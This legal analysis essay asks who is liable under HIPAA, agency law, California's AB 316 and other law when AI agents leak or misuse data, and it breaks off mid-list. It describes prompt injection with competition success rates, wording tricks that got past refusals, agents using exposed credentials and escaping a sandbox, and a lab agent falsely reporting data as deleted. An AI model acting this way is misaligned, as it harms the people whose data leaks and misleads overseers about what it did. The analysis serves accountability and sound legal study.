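# Who answers when an AI agent leaks or misuses data: existing privacy and liability law applied to agent failures

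## How agents leak and misuse data, and what the law asks about it

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal, choosing its own steps and using tools such as email, databases and web access. Businesses now let agents read mailboxes, patient files and account records, and act on what they find. Some agents have sent data to people with no right to it, and others have entered computer systems without authorisation. The law that decides who is responsible is mostly older than the technology, and legislators wrote nearly all of it with people, companies and ordinary software in mind. In the United States it includes the health privacy statute HIPAA (1996), privacy and record-keeping rules for financial firms, consumer protection law, computer-misuse statutes and the law of negligence. In Europe it is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied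 since 2018.

One agent can involve several parties. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses it for their own tasks. The vendor sells or hosts it, and the model developer trained the language model it runs on. For example, a clinic with 4,000 patients might buy a billing and scheduling agent from a vendor, which runs the agent on a model developer's model. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 135 healthcare administration tasks, such as getting an insurer's prior approval for treatment and appealing refused claims, in a mock patient-record system, two insurer portals and a fax system. They found a wide gap between what the agents of early 2026 could do and what the work demands, but nothing stops a clinic from deploying an agent before that gap closes.

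### How data moves through an agent

Suppose a patient emails a clinic to move an appointment and ask why her insurer refused a claim. The vendor's software assembles a prompt, the text the model receives, from the vendor's standing instructions, the clinic's settings, the patient's email and perhaps some notes from earlier sessions. The model outputs text that includes a request to use a tool, such as a lookup in the patient record. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model, which generates the next step. This loop repeats until the model produces a final reply. Unless the vendor or the clinic runs the model on its own machines, each pass sends the accumulated text to the model developer's servers.

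The patient sees a two-line message about her appointment on Thursday at ten, but her diagnosis codes may have gone to the vendor, the model developer and the insurer's portal. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes calls to internet tools as "de facto partial outputs". These outputs leave the organisation mid-task, and the user and the clinic may never see them.

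A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the vendor adds memory as a separate component. Short-term memory holds the current task, and long-term memory carries facts about people and past jobs into later sessions. How finely the vendor divides that memory greatly affects privacy. At one extreme, AEPD describes a single store that takes in everything and leaves the agent to control what it draws on. At the other, each purpose, case and user has a separate compartment.

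Logs are also a form of memory, although operators keep them to trace errors and attacks. If the clinic uses one agent for billing, scheduling and staff rotas, the model's logs collect personal data from all three, possibly on another company's servers. The clinic can't simply switch the logs off. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that a medical agent must be auditable, and that the audit trail may itself contain intimate patient information.

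*AgentLeak* (2026) distinguishes seven channels through which data can leak in systems that combine several agents. One of its sample requests, which could come from the clinic, is to book a follow-up based on a patient's lab results and sort out the insurance with the billing department. In its test cases, sensitive fields outnumber permitted ones by 9.7 to 1, so the agent should leave alone most of the data it can reach. Containment is the general term for technical and organisational limits on what data an agent can reach, where it can send data and what it can do without approval.

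### Four failures

In failure A, an outsider plants text, called an injected instruction, in something the agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if the clinic had written it. For example, an injected instruction in an ordinary message to the clinic might cause the agent to email patient records to a stranger. This can happen because the agent's loop feeds instructions and data to the model as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which is which. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, consider this a structural feature of these systems that no bug fix will remove. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which newer models have since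 replaced. Even the lowest rate means one success in 200 attempts, and an attempt may take no more than sending an email.

In Failure B, which can happen without an attacker, the agent discloses more than the task requires. For example, an insurer wants proof of one visit and the agent attaches the whole chart. Agents that write software have made similar disclosures. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reported a finding by the company Glow that agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories, some of them showing customer records. An agent can also access more data than it needs without disclosing it. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) examines "silent" access, where a medical agent retrieves a patient's direct identifiers for a task that does not need them and no identifier appears in the answer. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard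 can still apply, because it generally limits use as well as disclosure.

Failure C comes from memory. The agent keeps data from one task or client and uses it in another, so that one patient's debts turn up in a letter about someone else. If the vendor pools memory across its customers, the letter may come from a different clinic. Pooling is tempting because it can improve the agent's work. In *PiSAs* (2026), a study of agents that serve several users, a memory design with a shared store raised the completeness of the work from 58.9% to 65.5%. It also raised the rate of visibility violations, in which information becomes visible where it should not, from 11.0% to 36.5%, and privacy instructions alone did not eliminate the leakage. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) describes a subtler version. In its 288 synthetic cases, no single session contains the sensitive fact,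 so a filter that searches each session separately would not find it, but an agent that joins records from several sessions can state it.

In failure D the agent enters a stranger's computer system to finish its task. For example, the clinic's agent, stuck on a claim, might find a working login for the insurer's internal system and use it. In October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that agents from several developers had used credentials left exposed to reach live systems at Indian organisations during testing, and had read personal data. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) reports that the organisations had not noticed. A few weeks later the software company WorkOS blamed a bulk retrieval of its customer records on an agent that a security researcher had been running in a benchmark test. The researcher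 said the agent had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to hold it. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that WorkOS also listed four security gaps that had let the agent in, so the victim's conduct is also part of the argument over blame.

### Two weeks in a laboratory

Shapira and colleagues observed several of these failures in February 2026. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, access to a Discord chat server, and its own virtual machine, which kept it separate from personal computers. Within those machines, the agents had unrestricted command-line access and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty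 AI researchers interacted with the agents, some of them trying hard to cause failures.

A researcher who was not the agent's owner told it that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records with senders, subject lines and message numbers, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. After a further request, it supplied the full text of nine unrelated emails. In another test, the team planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in a fictional owner's mailbox. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but it sent the whole email unredacted when the researcher asked for that instead. The refusal evidently depended on the wording of the request and hardly at all on the sensitivity of the data.

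One agent then published an account of its first week's work that named six researchers without their consent. No attacker was involved. After a complaint, the agent removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the text of the current session. That should concern anyone who has to promise a patient that her data are deleted. Elsewhere, in a delayed form of failure A, a researcher got an agent to store a link to a document that the researcher could keep editing, and instructions that later appeared there shaped what the agent did.

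The agents also refused many attempts to manipulate them, including hidden instructions in images and fake override commands. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur. A rate measured in such a permissive set-up would be of little use to a careful clinic.

### How often agents leak

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents leak data. The team ran 12 agents, each a pairing of a model with the software around it, on 936 office tasks in synthetic mailboxes, documents, calendars and similar applications. The agents could finish every task without revealing protected information and were never instructed to reveal any. Protected information still reached a forbidden recipient in 32.5% of tasks for the best agent (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) and 94.4% for the worst (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's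 agent kit). When the team ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher.

Those figures overstate the everyday risk, probably by a lot, because the team worded the instructions to encourage oversharing and kept only the tasks on which a different agent had already leaked. The comparisons within the study are more useful. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, 11 points more than in Claude Code, so a leak can depend on the vendor's choices as well as the model developer's. Agents leaked obvious secrets least often, with averages of 17.1% for credit-card details and 29.4% for Social Security numbers, against 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Most of the information a scheduling agent handles is like those last two categories and doesn't look sensitive.

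*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. The tasks included planted traps but were not selected by whether an agent had leaked. The models leaked nothing on 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but completed only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences without a leak. Most of that drop comes from multiplying the chances across tasks. If a model has an 89.5% chance of leaking nothing on each task and the tasks are independent, its chance of leaking nothing across six is 0.895⁶, or about 51%. An agent that handles a clinic's mail all day does far more than six tasks.

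Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks happened on tasks that the agent otherwise completed, so a manager who checks only that the appointment was booked will miss most of them. Telling the agent to protect privacy changed the per-task leak rate by at most 3.2 percentage points across three models, and raised it for one of them. A planning procedure that made the agent work out who would learn what before it sent anything cut per-task failures by 53% to 80%, but took about 3.9 times as long on the one model the team timed. Both this study and *AgentCIScope* used synthetic data and language models as judges, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a court deciding whether a deployer was careless will want to know that better precautions exist and that they slow the agent down.

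### What the law asks

One of the laboratory agents disabled its owner's email program at a stranger's request, to protect the stranger's secret. Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault: the stranger, the agent, the owner, who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software, and the company behind the model. They leave the question open, but a regulator handling a complaint would have to answer it.

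Rules written for AI offer little help so far. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers most agents as "AI systems", but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are defined by product type or by a list of intended uses, and an agent may fall outside both. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It argues that the Act deals inadequately with agents that carry personal data from one context into another, which is roughly what happens in failures B and C. In the United States, Congress is considering bills on the most advanced AI but has enacted none of them. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from pleading that the AI acted on its own, but removing that defence does not establish that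 anyone is liable. Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, has plans for 2027. Liability for a leak in late 2026 would therefore depend almost entirely on older law.

Under each of the older regimes a court or regulator has to answer the same five questions:

1. Is this party regulated? HIPAA binds certain health organisations and their contractors. A clinic that bills insurers electronically is inside it, while the model developer's position depends on what it does with patient data and for whom.
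2. Whose act was it? The agent is not a legal person, so the law must attribute the email it sent to somebody else or to nobody.
3. What standard applied? Some rules require reasonable precautions. Others require intention or knowledge, which is awkward when the only thing that "chose" to open the insurer's system was software.
4. Who can enforce? It may be a national regulator, a state attorney general or the patient herself, and under some statutes the patient has no claim at all.
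5. What is the sanction? The possibilities include a fine, compensation, an order to change practices and, for some computer offences, prison.

Jenkins and colleagues point out that legal duties exist, but they attach to roles and sectors that do not neatly match an agent's workflow. The law may therefore treat the clinic, the vendor and the model developer differently over the same email. Disputes tend to start with whether the clinic can disown what its agent sent, because if it can, it has much less to argue about afterwards.

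## Whether an agent's act counts as its deployer's act

When the clinic's agent emails a chart to the wrong person, the clinic can argue that the email was not its act, or accept the email as its own and argue that it took proper care. The first argument is about attribution, the rules that decide whose conduct an act legally is, and the second is about fault. A clinic that loses on attribution can still owe nothing if the law penalises only carelessness and the clinic was careful. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence, so far more depends on attribution.

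Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to someone without deciding whether the system is itself a legal person. They also treat the practical governance of AI systems as separate from that question.

### Why agency law does not fit

Agency law, the common law on people who act for others, does not count software as an agent under its standard summary in the United States, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents. As Dalton Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020), both parties must be persons, and the Restatement treats a computer program as a mere instrumentality of whoever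 uses it.

Broadening the definition of "person" would not solve the problem, because under the Restatement an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. A court can ask a billing clerk what she believed and judge whether the belief was reasonable, but it has no accepted way to do that with an AI billing agent. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user has plainly authorised only some methods, but never said which. With human agents, the law handles such gaps partly through duties of loyalty, and principals use pay, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit. Kolt doubts that these will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

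Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, likewise find that the engineering concept of an agent covers only part of the legal one. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more hopeful. They argue that ordinary software design addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than legal discipline does with a human agent. They point in particular to the client-server arrangement, in which one program must request data or actions from another. This is a good argument for containing agents through software design, but it doesn't settle who is liable when containment fails.

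So the clinic is not, strictly, the software's principal. It also can't argue, as a principal might, that the agent exceeded its authority, because software has no authority to exceed. Lawyers have instead argued by analogy, and their proposals fall into four groups.

### The agent as an instrument

On the instrument view, only the person using a program acts in the legal sense, and they act through it as they would through a fax machine. Contract law has treated programs this way for decades. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

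The best-known decision on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from the chatbot's answer ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website.

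People now quote those words as Air Canada's own, but they are Rivers's interpretation of an argument that the airline barely explained. Besides attributing the chatbot's statements to Air Canada, Rivers found the airline at fault for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision is weak authority. The tribunal hears small claims, Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the order does not bind other courts. The case was also easy, since the chatbot only supplied words on the company's own website. A case in which an agent finds and uses a stranger's password would be harder. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, objects that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao would keep ordinary product law for pure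 tool use and treat "autonomous drift" and joint planning between user and agent as separate categories.

Defenders of the instrument view can reply that layers of automation do not erase the human decision to set a goal and deploy a system. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* argues this, following incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic breached other companies during tests. The argument is convincing on attribution but much weaker on fault, because a person can take every reasonable precaution when deploying an agent. It also does not settle whose instrument the agent is when a clinic uses it, a vendor runs it and a model developer supplies the model.

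### The agent as an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, the scope covers assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct by which the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, traditionally called a frolic. The employer is therefore liable if a driver on a delivery round hits a pedestrian, but generally not if the accident happens after the driver has borrowed the van for a weekend at the beach.

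Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis, both of whom Kolt cites, have developed versions of this analogy for AI. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* helps explain its appeal. It holds that agency law lets people act through others while ensuring that they do not escape the consequences. If a clinic would answer for a careless billing clerk, it seems odd to excuse the clinic because it replaced her with software.

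The frolic exception is hard to apply to AI agents because it depends on the employee's own purposes, and a billing agent never leaves its work for personal reasons. If the exception can never apply, the deployer answers for every wrong the agent commits, which is more than an employer has to answer for. If it applies whenever the agent departs from its task, the deployer escapes liability in many of the cases where victims most need a defendant. The best fix is to ignore purpose and ask whether the agent was doing the job it was given. In failure D, the clinic had given its agent the job of getting a claim paid, and the agent did that job in an outrageous way by entering the insurer's system.

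Control is also a problem, because the Restatement defines an employee as an agent whose principal has the right to control how the work is done. A clinic that rents an AI agent from a vendor may have little of that control, which makes it more like a business that hires an outside billing company. Clients are not generally liable for an independent contractor's wrongs. Chang (2026) counters in *Algorithm as Agent* that a right of control counts even if nobody exercises it, and that customers of hiring software can switch features off, audit results, override decisions or cancel the contract. But some courts require more intrusive control before they call someone an employee, and the power to cancel a subscription is much weaker than control over which attachment the agent picks.

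### An objective standard for software without intentions

Ayres and Balkin note that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so a company could avoid liability that depends on intention by using software. They propose that courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Courts should also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, whatever those people actually intended. Where the law already sets a higher standard, as for a fiduciary, that standard should also apply to work done by AI, so that nobody can lower their duty of care by replacing a human with a program.

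This approach borrows from the employer analogy but assigns duties to more parties. In the case of the misdirected chart, the clinic would answer for how it used and supervised the agent, the model developer for careless design or training, and the vendor for hosting a program with foreseeable risks. Ayres and Balkin also expect designers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and they argue that a warning does not excuse a careless design.

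Statutes that require knowledge or purpose, as some computer-crime laws do, pose a serious difficulty. Ayres and Balkin would apply a reasonableness standard there too, but a court ordinarily can't replace a fault element that the legislature wrote. They argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind mainly to protect human liberty, for instance so that speakers don't censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit, and that a program has no liberty to protect. But the defendant would be the clinic or one of its staff, who do have liberty to protect. Ayres and Balkin's theory fairly describes existing law where negligence is already the test, but elsewhere it is a proposal for legislators.

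### Legal personality

The most radical proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person that can owe duties and be sued. Kolt traces the debate to Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The argument starts from the cases that trouble Yao, where no human chose or foresaw the harmful act and it may seem unfair to hold a person responsible. The law also already recognises persons without minds, such as companies.

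Companies, however, have directors and assets. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons, including the Roman *universitas*, the corporation, the Hindu idol and the river, have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An agent may have no such officeholder. It would also own nothing unless somebody gave it money, so a patient could win her case and collect nothing while the companies that profited from the agent avoided liability.

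Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents can answer that a statute could require each agent to carry insurance. But the deployer or vendor would have to pay the premiums, and a legislature could require them to insure without making the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay conclude that attributing an agent's acts to human or corporate actors already serves the practical purposes for which others want personhood. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect AI agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if humans performed them, and want agents designed to obey human laws.

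### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor as agent

The most important American case on delegation to AI concerns job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, which he could do because the federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer.

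In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) recounts, she also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she allowed the claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls harder on a protected group whatever its purpose. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Judge Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by date of birth. She read the statutes as drawing no distinction between delegating to an automated agent and delegating to a human one.

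The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, Inc., a company that can consent to act for others and be sued. The software is only the tool it uses. *Mobley* is therefore consistent with the Restatement, although commentators sometimes describe it as if the algorithm had become an agent. The ruling adds a defendant, and the employers could still be liable for their own hiring.

No court has yet decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether it discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She has also let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the collective and refuse certification of wider classes. Workday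 argues that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

Chang proposes deciding whether a vendor is an employer's agent by how much of the hiring decision the employer has delegated to it. A vendor whose software rejects applicants before any human sees them would be an agent, unlike one that only supplies a database. The vendor of a recommendation tool would also be an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the tool. The publisher of an open model that an employer runs itself would not be an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

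By that test, a vendor whose system chooses which records go to an insurer is more like Workday than like the maker of a spreadsheet. But the patient can't rely on that result alone, because Mobley's claim depends on the words "any agent" in employment statutes. A privacy claim would need its own legal basis (HIPAA, for example, has its own agency rule).

### What California's AB 316 removes and what it leaves

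California has legislated on the excuse that Rivers found remarkable. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. When a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused the plaintiff harm, the defendant may not assert as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The definition of artificial intelligence covers machine-based systems that vary in autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, which easily includes agents built on language models.

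The section covers the clinic, which used the agent, and the model developer, which developed the underlying model. It also covers a vendor that built the software around the model, although a mere reseller might argue that it did none of the three things. The section is about lawsuits by people who say they were harmed, so it has no obvious role when a regulator imposes a penalty.

Legislators acted before the defence had become a problem. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with it and cited *Moffatt* as an attempt. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as banning any evidence about how an AI system behaved, which could matter to causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence, and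 the enacted text allows evidence on all three subjects.

A clinic sued over a leaked chart can therefore still use these arguments:

- **Causation.** The leak came from somewhere else, or the patient would have suffered the same harm without it.
- **Foreseeability.** No reasonable clinic could have expected the agent to do this.
- **The fault of others.** The vendor left outgoing email unrestricted, or a stranger planted the instruction.

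The argument that others were at fault may cover any other "person or entity". An agent is presumably neither, so a jury could divide the blame among the clinic, the vendor and the stranger but could not assign a share to the agent.

Defendants can no longer argue that the AI acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and a competent lawyer will probably do so. That argument becomes less persuasive with each published study of how agents leak data. Connecticut has passed a narrower rule, in force since 1 October 2026. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes it as barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

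### A planted instruction and a disobeyed one

In failure A, a stranger sends the clinic a message containing hidden text that causes the agent to email him forty patient files. This is difficult for the instrument view because the stranger was also briefly using the instrument, and nobody calls a thief's crash in a stolen van the owner's driving. But there is a strong case that the disclosure was still the clinic's, because the clinic had connected the agent to its records and told it to act on incoming mail.

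The employer analogy leads to the same result more directly. A receptionist who is tricked into handing over files is still doing her job, though badly, rather than pursuing business of her own, so her employer is liable if she was careless. A perfect forgery might deceive any sensible receptionist, and then there is no negligence to attribute to the employer. But very few receptionists would send out forty patients' files because of an instruction in somebody's letter, so the agent fell well short of the standard expected of a human in the same job.

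Under a negligence standard, the clinic can argue that the stranger's deliberate wrongdoing broke the chain of causation. Courts tend to reject this argument when the wrongdoing is the risk the defendant should have guarded against. Injected instructions look like such a risk, since even the most resistant model in the public competition sometimes followed them. The stranger may deserve most of the blame, but if nobody can identify him, the patient will seek compensation from the clinic and the vendor.

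Suppose the clinic in failure B had told the agent to send insurers only the record of the visit in question, but the agent attached the whole chart. On the instrument view, the instruction is a setting that did not work, and the email is still the clinic's. Employment cases support the same conclusion. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who obstructed a rival's bus, although the company had expressly forbidden it, because he could still be acting in the course of his employment. The GDPR has its own case law on staff who disobey instructions.

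The instruction is relevant to fault because it shows that the clinic had thought about the danger, but it probably carries little weight. Telling agents to protect privacy made little difference in the tests by Staab and colleagues. A clinic will struggle to show that it took reasonable care if it could have blocked the agent's access to the rest of the chart but relied on a sentence in the settings instead.

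## The business associate: who is bound by HIPAA when an agent handles patient data

HIPAA binds only covered entities and business associates. Anyone else can hold a patient's chart without owing her a duty under HIPAA, so when a clinic's agent leaks a record, the companies behind the agent can be liable under HIPAA only if they belong to one of those two groups.

A covered entity is a health plan, a clearinghouse (a company that converts health data between formats) or a provider that sends health information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. The clinic is therefore a covered entity. A therapist who takes only cash and never files a claim may not be one.

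### The definition, element by element

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) makes someone a business associate who is:

1. a person, which includes a company,
2. acting on behalf of a covered entity,
3. other than as a member of its workforce,
4. who creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information (PHI),
5. for a function that HIPAA regulates, such as claims processing, billing or practice management.

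Lawyers, accountants, consultants and administrative contractors also qualify as business associates if their services involve receiving PHI. A subcontractor that handles PHI for another business associate qualifies too.

The vendor is a business associate because it is a company outside the clinic's workforce, does the clinic's billing and scheduling, and keeps the agent's prompts, memory and logs on its servers. If it only sold software that the clinic installed on its own machines, and had no access to those machines, it would never receive or maintain PHI and would not be a business associate. The vendor might also be a covered entity itself, as a clearinghouse. The definition of a clearinghouse includes a billing service that converts health information from a nonstandard format into a standard transaction, and an agent that turns a doctor's free-text notes into an electronic claim comes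 close to doing that.

Whether HIPAA binds the model developer depends on where the model runs. If the vendor calls the model over the internet, the developer receives PHI on every pass of the agent's loop and is the vendor's subcontractor. If the vendor downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, the developer receives no PHI, and HIPAA does not bind it even if the model malfunctions.

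| Party | What it does with PHI | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Treats patients and bills insurers electronically | Covered entity |
| Vendor | Hosts the agent, its memory and its logs | Business associate |
| Model developer serving the model online | Receives each prompt | Business associate, as subcontractor |
| Developer of an open model the vendor runs | Nothing | Outside HIPAA |
| Cloud host | Stores the vendor's data | Business associate, as subcontractor |
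| Insurer whose portal the agent uses | Receives claims as the payer | Covered entity |
| Internet provider | Carries the traffic | Conduit, outside HIPAA |
| Online tool the agent finds for itself | Receives whatever the agent sends | Open to argument |

A company that meets the definition of a business associate is one even if nobody signed the required business associate agreement (BAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes and enforces the HIPAA rules, explained this in the preamble to its 2013 revision. A customer without a BAA also violates the rules. HHS reports that its Office for Civil Rights settled with a covered entity that had stored the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA.

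### What the agent itself is

An AI agent can't be a business associate, because a business associate must be a "person". The HIPAA rules define a person as a natural person, a trust or estate, a partnership, a corporation or "other entity, public or private". That last phrase is open-ended, but everything listed before it can own property and be sued, and software can't do either. The agent can't be a subcontractor for the same reason, since the rules also define a subcontractor as a person.

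An AI agent is not part of a clinic's workforce either, because workforce means employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under an organisation's direct control. A vendor may advertise a "digital employee", but the clinic still needs a BAA. HHS lets a clinic treat a human contractor stationed on its premises as either workforce or a business associate. If such a contractor has no BAA, HHS assumes the contractor is workforce, according to commentary reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's annotated copy of the rules. A company running software on remote servers hardly fits the description of a contractor stationed on the premises.

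Under HIPAA, an agent is part of an information system. The Security Rule, at 45 CFR 164.312(a)(1), requires regulated organisations to limit access to electronic PHI to people and "software programs" that have been granted access rights, so somebody at the clinic or the vendor has to decide what rights the agent gets. In 2013 HHS confirmed that the rules protect PHI stored in a photocopier or fax machine, even if nobody meant to store it there, and that the organisation should remove the data before returning a leased machine. An agent's memory and logs store data in a similar way, but hold much more of it.

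The regulation defines a disclosure as releasing, transferring, giving access to or otherwise divulging information outside the entity that holds it. An organisation whose agent emails a patient's chart to a stranger has therefore made a disclosure, regardless of why the agent sent it.

### The chain of subcontractors

Congress made business associates directly liable under HIPAA in 2009, and HHS extended that liability to their subcontractors in 2013. HHS reasoned that protection should not lapse merely because work passes to a company with no direct relationship with the clinic. The duties therefore apply "no matter how far 'down the chain'" the data goes. The clinic signs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the vendor, the vendor signs one with the model developer, and the model developer signs one with its cloud host. The clinic does not need a contract with the model developer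 and may not know which developer the vendor uses.

Agents tend to lengthen this chain. The vendor may rent its memory database from one company and send its logs to another for monitoring. HHS makes an exception when a business associate discloses data for its own management or legal needs. The recipient must promise confidentiality but does not become a business associate. A vendor probably can't use this exception for log monitoring that keeps the clinic's agent working, because the monitoring company is then helping to perform the service and HHS would probably regard it as a subcontractor.

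A company that only carries PHI is a conduit, not a business associate. HHS calls this exception narrow and limits it to couriers, such as the US Postal Service, and their electronic equivalents, such as internet service providers. A conduit may store data temporarily during delivery and may look at it only randomly or infrequently, for example to check that a transmission arrived. HHS distinguishes conduits from business associates by "the transient versus persistent nature" of their opportunity to see the data.

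A model developer that deletes every prompt immediately has only a weak argument that its transient opportunity to access PHI makes it a conduit, because the exception covers only transmission services. The developer's computers must process the chart's contents to produce a reply, whereas a courier can deliver an envelope without opening it. A service that routes an agent's requests to different models is a closer case, but if it keeps copies for its customers to inspect, it is storing PHI and is not a conduit.

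HHS treats a cloud host as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted PHI and has no key, because the host still maintains the data. Encryption keeps strangers from reading a file, but it doesn't stop the file from being corrupted or lost, and the Security Rule also covers those risks. HHS does adjust the host's duties to the service it provides. If only the clinic controls who can view the records, the clinic can check users' identities while the host secures its own administrative tools. A host is not responsible for failures caused solely by the customer, such as a clinic giving its agent a password that opens every chart.

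### What a BAA must contain

The required terms are in 45 CFR 164.504(e), which Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces. A BAA has to state how the business associate may use PHI, and commit it to:

- use or disclose PHI only as the contract permits or the law requires,
- maintain appropriate safeguards and follow the Security Rule,
- report breaches and any other use or disclosure outside the contract,
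- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions,
- make PHI available so that patients can see their records, have them amended and learn of certain disclosures,
- follow the Privacy Rule when it carries out one of the covered entity's own duties,
- open its relevant books and records to HHS,
- return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible.

It must also let the covered entity end the contract over a material violation.

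A BAA cannot authorise a use that would break the Privacy Rule if the clinic did it, except for the business associate's own management and administration or for data aggregation relating to the clinic's health care operations. These exceptions matter in failure C if the vendor pools memory across clinics. Data aggregation allows a vendor to combine several clinics' records, for example to compare their refusal rates. It does not allow the vendor to show one clinic's patient data to another clinic's patients, and no clause in the BAA could allow it. A vendor that wanted to train a product for general sale on the clinic's identifiable records would have to classify the training as management and administration, which seems hard to justify.

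Some duties bind the business associate directly, whatever its contract contains. HHS lists ten failures for which it can take action against one:

1. withholding records or cooperation from an HHS investigation,
2. retaliating against someone who complains,
3. failing to comply with the Security Rule,
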